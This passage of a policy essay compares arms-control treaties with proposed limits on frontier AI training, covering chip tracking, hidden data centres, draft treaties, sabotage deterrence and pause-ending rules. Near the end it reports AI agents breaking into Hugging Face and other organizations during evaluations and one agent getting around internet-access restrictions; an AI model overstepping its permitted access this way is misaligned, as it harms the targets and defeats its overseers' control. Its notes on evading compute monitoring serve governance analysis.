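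The declaration was weaker than a 2022 statement by the same three countries together with Britain and France, which at least mentioned disarmament. Daryl Kimball makes the comparison in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He adds that the five governments have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. On the flight home, Trump told a reporter that cutting weapons was "hard to do psychologically".

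ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept because it would probably stay under 700 even if it filled every launcher it has, but for the same reason the limit would barely constrain China at first. The limit could matter later if China kept building, but without inspections the United States and Russia might soon doubt that the limit was holding.

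### What ended the treaties

All four treaties ended by announced withdrawal or scheduled expiry, which gave rivals time to prepare, rather than by a secret breakout that surprised them. Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the ABM and INF treaties, and New START expired on schedule.

Alleged cheating was decisive only for the INF Treaty, and even then the United States took years to withdraw. President Obama accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but stayed in, hoping to bring it back into compliance. President Trump withdrew in 2019. China was a second reason for leaving, since most of its land-based missiles had ranges that the treaty prohibited for the United States and Russia.

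A third state has been a problem for every recent agreement between Washington and Moscow. The ABM Treaty prohibited defences that President George W. Bush said he needed against countries such as North Korea and Iran. DiNanno argued that China's build-up meant a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense. His argument has some force over a decade or two, but much less over the single year Putin offered, in which China would add perhaps 100 warheads to an arsenal about a sixth the size of America's.

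Shifts in power weakened restraint in two opposite ways. By 1934 Japan had become stronger and more ambitious, and it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain or America. In 2001, by contrast, Russia was too poor to punish the United States for leaving the ABM Treaty, so the threat of a renewed arms race, which reciprocity relies on, had lost much of its force. Russia later built new weapons meant to get past American defences, but they took more than fifteen years to appear.

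New technology played a smaller part in ending these treaties than one might expect. American engineers had made progress on interceptors by 2001 but had no working national defence, and Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty largely so that they could test and build one. Aircraft were making the battleship obsolete by the 1930s, yet Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty partly to build bigger battleships.

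Changes of government come closest to a common cause of the treaties' ends. President Clinton had tried to adapt the ABM Treaty, but President Bush announced withdrawal from it within eleven months of taking office. President Biden extended New START in his first two weeks, and Trump let it lapse. In Japan, naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in 1932, and the military soon dominated policy. Vaynman credits domestic upheaval with making agreements possible, but it can also destroy them. Still, the new leaders were mostly acting on grievances their predecessors had known about, so a change of government may explain the timing of a treaty's end better than the reason for it.

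### Do fifteen or thirty years count as success?

How long restraint lasts depends partly on what the parties promised. The Washington treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936, and New START was to last ten years with a possible extension of five. Both ran their full term, so they succeeded as postponements. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, so they fell short of their aim even though they lasted about twice as long.

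The four treaties were in force for 22 years on average. If a limit with that average lifespan is equally likely to end in any given year, it has about a 63% chance of lasting ten years, a 25% chance of lasting thirty and a 10% chance of lasting fifty. These odds are probably too favourable, since they come from famous treaties. Two other agreements between Washington and Moscow, SALT II in 1979 and START II in 1993, never took effect.

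Rivals can also be close to having the forbidden weapon when a limit ends, however long it lasted. A limit that leaves equipment and design teams in place delays the weapon by little more than the years it is in force. Japan began designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in 1934 and started building it in November 1937, less than a year after the treaty expired. New START left thousands of warheads in storage, which both sides could load onto existing missiles much faster than they could make new ones. The INF Treaty left the parties further from the weapons it banned, because they destroyed the missiles and had to develop or adapt others.

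A temporary limit is also more valuable if the rivalry eases while it is in force. During the ABM Treaty's thirty years, the Soviet Union collapsed without a nuclear war, and both arsenals shrank by more than half from their peaks. The treaty was at most part of the reason, but a ten-year limit would have ended at one of the most hostile moments of the Cold War. By contrast, when the Washington treaty expired, Japan's government was far more aggressive than the one that had signed it.

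A series of limits can last longer than any one of them. The United States stopped observing SALT II in 1986, and the next treaty on long-range weapons, START I, took effect only in 1994. The Los Angeles Times therefore slightly overstates the continuity of limits when it describes New START's end as leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. Another gap followed when START I expired in December 2009, and for fourteen months neither side could inspect the other. Neither government used that gap to start an arms race, because both were already negotiating the replacement, but in 2026 they had no replacement under negotiation.

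## How far AI resembles the cases that held

Washington and Moscow could limit missile launchers partly because they could count them by satellite. AI, by contrast, is mostly software, and the chips that run it also do ordinary commercial work. Of the many forms a limit on AI could take, the closest to past treaties would stop companies and governments from training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) beyond an agreed size or level of ability. The table compares that kind of limit with the five cases.

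| Feature | Biological weapons | Antarctica | Ozone treaty | Nuclear nonproliferation | Great-power arms limits | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | Very low | High on land, low at sea | High in the air, though tracing the source is harder | High at declared plants, low elsewhere | High for ships, launchers and large tests | High for big data centres, low for almost everything else |
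| Separability of forbidden from permitted work | Low | High for drilling, low for surveys | High | Low until a late stage | Mostly high | Low by purpose, higher by scale |
| Reward for being first | Small for most armies | None so far | Modest profits | Large, but others can respond | Moderate | Unknown, perhaps very large |
| Capable actors | Dozens of states and some small groups | A few dozen states | Chemical firms in many countries | At least 31 states explored a bomb | Two to five | A few companies, with many others months behind |
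| Substitutes | Other weapons | Oil and minerals elsewhere | Good ones, developed mostly after signing | A protector's guarantee, for some | Weapons the treaty left out | Existing and narrower AI |
| Shared fear of the outcome | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong for nuclear war | Disputed |

### Which technologies defeat agreements

States have limited some dual-use technologies and failed to limit others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two features. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on how the technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. The second is integration, meaning how many military and civilian tasks use the technology and how cheaply it spreads.

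If military and civilian uses look alike, rivals need closer inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, inspectors will also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. States can often cope with one of these problems, but rarely both.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with few or no inspections, as with warships |
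| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | The "dead zone", as with drones and cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, which they split into 29 cases because some changed over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone. Four produced no agreement, and the fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members still cannot check one another's compliance.

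A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, unlike the space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the 1972 limits possible, whereas Vaynman's earlier work with Coe gave more credit to better satellites. Spacecraft moved in the opposite direction, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

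Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, so inspectors would need access to the code, which could also reveal a great deal about other weapons and products. They expect limits on military AI to fail for this reason, even if rivals come to want them. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

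Their placement of AI goes beyond their evidence. They left out enabling technologies such as microprocessors, which only support or improve weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. They also had military uses in mind. A limit on training the largest systems would cover both civilian and military projects, so inspectors would need to know only how much computation a project used, not its purpose. That would put AI closer to warships, which are easy to recognize but have many uses.

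Harack and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is more doubtful, even about data centres. It considers a deal in which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. Every extra check faces the transparency-security trade-off, and better AI tools would not resolve it, because tools that help inspectors catch cheating also help them infer things they were not supposed to learn.

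The second scale is the harder one for AI. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not fear that visits to power stations would reveal much about their armed forces. A large data centre might serve banks, drug companies and an intelligence agency, so inspecting it might expose secrets unrelated to AI.

### What outsiders can see

The production of the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. They do not think anyone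 could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. A public survey that looked only for large sites had found the buildings housing about 15% of the chips.

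Their heat makes large data centres detectable. Ten thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers that look unusually tall for a building of only 2,000 square metres. An image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and with 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container.

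Electricity records could help inspectors find large data centres, but not small groups of chips. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips do. A government could also keep a large data centre out of the records by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. The paper also reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, a job that needs 100 megawatts now would need 10 in about five years.

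Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit a treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would cap a training run at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that rate. The table shows how long a secret cluster would take to reach three possible limits.

| Hidden H100s | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
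|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Clusters too small for satellites to spot pose little threat to a loose limit, but 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could break a strict one within a month. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a government worked hard at concealment, nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

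They admit that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen if a breach were discovered.

### What is hard to see

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable system with less computation. If the computation needed for a dangerous system fell tenfold, a treaty would have to lower its limit tenfold to keep covering that system, and a cheat with the same chips would finish in a tenth of the time. Inspectors cannot count algorithmic ideas, and it is hard to keep them secret. Ord studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos. He concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader that tried to keep its methods secret.

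A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Someone who steals a model's weights, unlike someone who steals a warhead, can copy them without limit. They can also run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it, so controls on training do little to contain a model that has leaked.

Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, but if the method keeps scaling, it could make frontier training hard to detect within a decade. A cheat could also rent computing power from several cloud companies and keep each order below the reporting threshold,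 as money launderers do with bank deposits.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that combining detection methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret. MIRI has a stake in the answer because it is promoting its own draft treaty. The paper also assumes that a strict agreement is already in force. Both assessments could be right, since spreading chips out helps a cheat much less once inspectors have tracked most of them.

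Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance on projects that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what they run
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

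The first three would give the strongest evidence, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment. Until researchers solve several hard problems, a determined state could probably get around it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes devices that could confirm how much computation a training run used and which safety tests the developer ran. The devices could reveal nothing about a data centre that lacked them, so a race could continue there in secret.

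Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, are available now, although Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they work. Biopreparat, with its tens of thousands of employees, is a discouraging precedent. Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of missing a secret project, all three would miss it one time in eight. But whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees, so a loyal or frightened staff would defeat both.

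### Treaties take years

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that AI may have advanced by the time diplomats finish negotiating. The next table shows the time from the start of formal talks or the first draft to the signing. The last column divides that time by four months, a figure explained below.

| Treaty | Talks or first draft | Signed | In force | Four-month periods before signing |
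|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | Less than 1 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 |
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1958 | December 1959 | June 1961 | 4.5 |
| ABM Treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 7.5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 9 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 11 |
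| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 18 |

AI can change a lot during negotiations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, about as long as the Montreal talks lasted. One test is weak evidence about AI as a whole, but it shows how quickly a negotiator's idea of what AI cannot do may become outdated.

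In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Every treaty in the table except the Washington one took more than four months to negotiate. With the same lag, anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as the best closed one at the start of talks before any of those treaties was signed.

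The lag may be longer than four months. On the furniture test it was about seven. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Even a lag of eight months would not change the comparison with the treaties.

These figures count against a treaty that tries to take back an existing capability, but they matter less for one that forbids the next step. Training open models also requires large clusters, so a limit on training would bind their makers as well as the companies ahead of them. The number of actors a treaty must cover is still small if it limits training, but very large if it tries to control who can run a model after its release.

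A treaty could also keep up with the technology better if governments could update it without renegotiating it. An AI agreement could let its members lower a computation limit by vote, as the Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already lists. But great powers may be less willing to be outvoted on AI than on refrigerants.

### What states would give up, and what they fear

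A country that stopped training larger AI systems would keep the models it had and could still build narrower ones, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. These substitutes might meet most commercial needs for years. They would be poor substitutes if the next systems could do most scientific research by themselves, the prospect that most attracts and frightens people. Governments were similarly unsure about substitutes for CFCs in 1987, but they risked more expensive refrigerators, while a country that gave up larger AI systems would risk military inferiority.

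Rival states share less fear of AI than they did of nuclear weapons. Several scholars discussed below point out that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real. Fear would not be enough by itself, since the Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months of Hiroshima. But without shared fear, a state has little reason to think its rival would rather stop than win the race.

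The United States and China share at least one narrow worry, the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. They reached an agreement about it in November 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes building on that agreement. It concerns how states use AI, which is the kind of rule Vaynman and Volpe consider more realistic. Sandia finds that the two governments disagree on broader matters, such as the role of the United Nations.

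### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Proposals for governing AI often borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the analogy object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. Software is also harder to detect than uranium and changes faster, and experts disagree more about the dangers of AI than about those of nuclear weapons.

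Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful in three ways. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan illustrates the last two uses, since it was a bold proposal that governments took seriously and is also a warning against plans that seem to preserve one side's lead.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but none of the three uses gives much reason to expect that an AI agreement would hold. The review also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI, so it cannot show how many experts reject the comparison.

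Fujimoto and Benz claim more boldly that nuclear policy is mature enough to serve as a template for controlling military AI. They note that it dealt with similarly high stakes and offers the longest record of hostile superpowers checking each other's compliance. They also choose it because AI researchers already know the basic ideas, but this familiarity makes the comparison easier to explain without making it more accurate.

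Fujimoto and Benz's own example, the INF Treaty, shows where the template stops working. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and they could do so with a neutron detector. Nobody has an instrument that can show, to both sides' satisfaction, whether an AI model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and they see a role for measures that build confidence through openness.

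The nuclear analogy is probably most useful for controlling materials. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical, expensive and made in few places. Hatz describes Baker's argument that, with hardware checks, AI limits could be about as hard to verify as nuclear ones. But chips don't emit radiation that inspectors could detect, and an AI model, unlike a bomb, can be copied from a stolen file.

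### Would a lead be decisive?

The most important unknown in the comparison is whether a state that cheated on AI limits could gain a lead too large for later punishment to matter. War on the Rocks argues that cooperation is most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead would last.

The short gap between open and closed models suggests that leads in AI do not last long, but Epoch measured that gap while everyone was racing. Under an agreement, the parties that complied would have stopped, and any party that cheated would be advancing alone, probably with much less compute.

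Suppose a secret project advances at a tenth of the normal pace. After two years it has gained 2.4 months of normal progress, less than the gap Epoch found. If its systems speed up its own research so that its pace doubles every six months, it has instead gained 1.8 months after one year, 9 after two and 38 after three. Finding the breach after one year would leave the other states time to respond, but finding it after three might not. The faster AI can improve AI, the better the monitoring has to be.

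A lead in AI would also have to produce military or economic power before it could protect a cheat from punishment. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and could not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Today a nuclear-armed state could punish a cheat however capable the cheat's models were, unless AI helped the cheat find that state's submarines or disable its command systems.

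Governments may disagree about how much it matters to lead in AI. Anthropic, an American company that sells AI, argues that democracies must lead and should protect their large advantage in compute, a policy it would gain from. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If he is right, Beijing may be less tempted than Washington assumes to cheat on an agreement in order to be first, but it may also see less to fear and so have less reason to sign one.

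Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, propose that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the data centres behind it before the lead becomes decisive. This would avoid the problem of punishing a state that had already won, but only if the attacker could find the data centres in time. It could also lead to war if one side mistook a permitted project for a forbidden one.

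The gap between leaders and followers is the easiest evidence to collect. If the gap grew from months to years as companies handed more of their research to AI, leads would be compounding, and a threat to resume the race would deter little. If the gap stayed short even then, punishing a breach late would still work. Trial restarts of idle data centres would show how quickly honest parties could respond to a breach. Military exercises could test whether better AI threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, but governments would almost certainly keep the results secret.

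## Proposals and first steps to restrain AI, and the central power they need

The most detailed draft treaty for halting AI would give the United States and China a joint veto over large training runs everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

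### A treaty run by two governments

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, but smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the limit by mid-2025, but could not retrain them heavily.

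Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a building that inspectors monitor. Members would have 120 days to declare these chips and move them if necessary. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a single small unmonitored cluster would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

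Tracking chips would not be enough for long, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. After a little more than four years at that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations could match what takes 10^24 today, and 16 unmonitored chips could finish it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

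An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the system. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The two governments would also have powers inside other countries. A laboratory in Paris that wanted to train a medium-sized language model would need written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector, both on site. A Dutch company could not sell chip-making machines to a South Korean one unless Washington and Beijing both agreed.

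The paper models its Executive Council on the board that oversees nuclear inspections. But that board has 35 members and decides by vote, which allowed it to report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 even though Russia and China voted against it. The Executive Council could never report either of its founders that way.

Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The case for such pressure is the strongest form of the weakest-link argument, since a single superintelligence built anywhere might kill everyone.

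Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which weakens it, since the paper's main argument is that nobody knows how. If the paper is right, the case for the treaty rests on preventing extinction, and the treaty's powers over chips and researchers are a drawback to weigh against that benefit.

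### Restraint by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states restrain rivals' bids for AI dominance without a treaty, by threatening sabotage. A state could start by covertly corrupting a rival's training run, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it largely exists already. To keep it from turning into war, they advise states to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

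Construction times suggest how often a state might have to attack a rival's data centres. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take twelve. If a rival could rebuild that quickly after each attack, holding it back for five years would take between five and fifteen attacks. Fewer might be enough, because replacing the chips might take much longer and fear of another attack might stop the rival sooner. But sabotage destroys equipment more easily than knowledge, and Iraq expanded its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

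Sabotage can also make a rival harder to watch. The attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to check its most important uranium. Similarly, a government that had lost one data centre would probably hide the next one it built.

Another idea is to enforce limits with chips that need permission to run, instead of with bombs. Finke describes proposals in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. This would be quick and bloodless, but any member could also withhold its key to win a trade dispute. Finke's own proposal is a limit on training computation among NATO countries and China. Because the hardware for withholding permission does not exist yet, Finke assumes that members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

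| Design | Who monitors | Who punishes | Who could abuse the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body and national spies | Members, by denying chips, imposing sanctions or disrupting a project | The two leading powers, if they act together against the rest |
| Finke's limit on computation | Mostly the members themselves | Members, through lost reputation and perhaps sanctions | A member that threatens to leave unless it gets its way |
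| Threatened sabotage | National spies | Any state able to attack | A state that treats a rival's ordinary business as a bid for dominance |
| Shared keys | The key holders, partly through the chips | Any key holder | A key holder that demands something in return for its key |

Deterrence by sabotage is formally the most decentralized of these proposals, since it has no council or inspectors. But only a few states have the spies and weapons to take part, and the rest have to live with the judgement of those few. Shared keys would spread power more evenly, but only among the states that held a key. The draft treaty is decentralized between Washington and Beijing, because neither can overrule the other, but highly centralized for all other states.

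### How a pause should end

A pause preserves options only if it can end. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defines success and ends the restrictions once members achieve it. Some of the treaties have an expiry date, and most let members leave with notice.

These treaties lack such criteria for good reason. The biological weapons ban has no end date because nobody expects those weapons to become safe. Arms limits between great powers can run for ten or fifteen years, after which the governments reassess the balance of power and negotiate again. A pause on AI is unusual because its supporters eventually want the banned technology, once research has made it safe, so they have to explain how anyone would know that it is.

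Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: researchers solving problems of AI control for years in a row, agreement that their methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They leave the details open. Finke compares several kinds of condition by how accurately they track the danger and how easily members could tell whether someone had met them.

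| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race as soon as it passes |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Others dispute whether the events justify leaving |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone causes an incident to prolong the pause |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | The project becomes very powerful compared with any one country |
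| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts and governments disagree about how much is enough |

The most accurate condition for lifting a limit is hard to write down. A treaty might, for example, require a system to resist every attempt to make it produce dangerous instructions. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have lifted its limit too early.

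Requiring a global project creates a different problem, because if all other developers had to stay under the old limit, the project would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Whoever ran it would be close to Bostrom's singleton. The pause is meant to keep decisions open, but it could result in one institution making the most important ones.

Under the 1969 convention on the law of treaties, a country can generally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the members consent or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but the test is strict.

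Voting rules matter as much as criteria. In the draft agreement, raising the limits takes the consent of both Council members, so either could prolong the pause alone. Finke's proposed agreement would instead end after five years unless members agreed to extend it by two years or accepted conditions for relaxing it, which a new organization would draw up in the meantime. A holdout could then end the pause by refusing both. The same difference in voting rules is why one Antarctic krill rule stayed in force and the other ended.

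To compare the effects of different voting rules, suppose each member has an 80% chance of voting to end the pause when ending it is safe, and a 20% chance when it is not.

| Who must agree to end the pause | Chance of ending it when that is safe | Chance of ending it when that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two members | 64% | 4% |
| All of five members | 33% | 0.03% |
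| Any three of five members | 94% | 6% |

Unanimity protects well against ending the pause too early, but with five members it would keep a needless pause in place two times out of three. A majority of five would make that mistake much less often, and would be only slightly worse than two vetoes at preventing an early end. However, the example assumes that members make honest and independent mistakes. A country that benefits from the freeze could vote to continue it however good the evidence was, and voting again the next year would not help. The United States might like a pause that preserved its lead, and China might like one that stopped the lead from growing.

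Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre in about that time. Most treaties require longer notice, and four months would give the other members little time to respond to a withdrawal. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and their draft prepares for a longer one, possibly lasting decades, that leaders could cut short. That is reasonable if leaders can be relied on to do so. Finke's five-year limit is less likely to become permanent, but it gives developers a date to prepare for. It would also slow AI more than pause it, because researchers could still improve their algorithms. A renewable term, with criteria that members publish early and a vote that no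 single country can block, would reduce the risks of a permanent halt and of developers preparing for a fixed end date, though the two leading powers would probably refuse to be outvoted.

### Companies that stopped while their rivals carried on

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This shows how hard it is to keep an unconditional promise when nobody else has made one, though Anthropic might still keep a promise that everyone made.

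A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

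OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests.

These pauses are evidence that a company can stop while its rivals continue. But each followed a failure that threatened the company with lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so stopping was partly in its own interest. Most of the pauses were also short. American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, according to Finke, so a two-week pause gives up about a fifteenth of that lead. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which would give up all of it.

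In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies have also asked for coordinated pacing in a letter.

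Bringing in evaluators is the only step a company can take alone without falling behind. The evaluators could also help with the other two steps, since companies that want to slow down together first need a way to check whether the others have slowed. At Davos earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Such statements are easy to make when no one has offered the speaker a deal to accept or refuse.

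Rivals would also catch up with a country that paused alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials have agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit how capable AI becomes. After a May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI, while the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that both governments worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI.

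In a September fact sheet on the next summit, the White House promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" in the article's title is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. It was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to reveal.

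Even a vague channel could be useful. If an AI agent from one country attacked the other's power grid without orders, a quick message might prevent retaliation against a government that meant no harm. But a government that had ordered the attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

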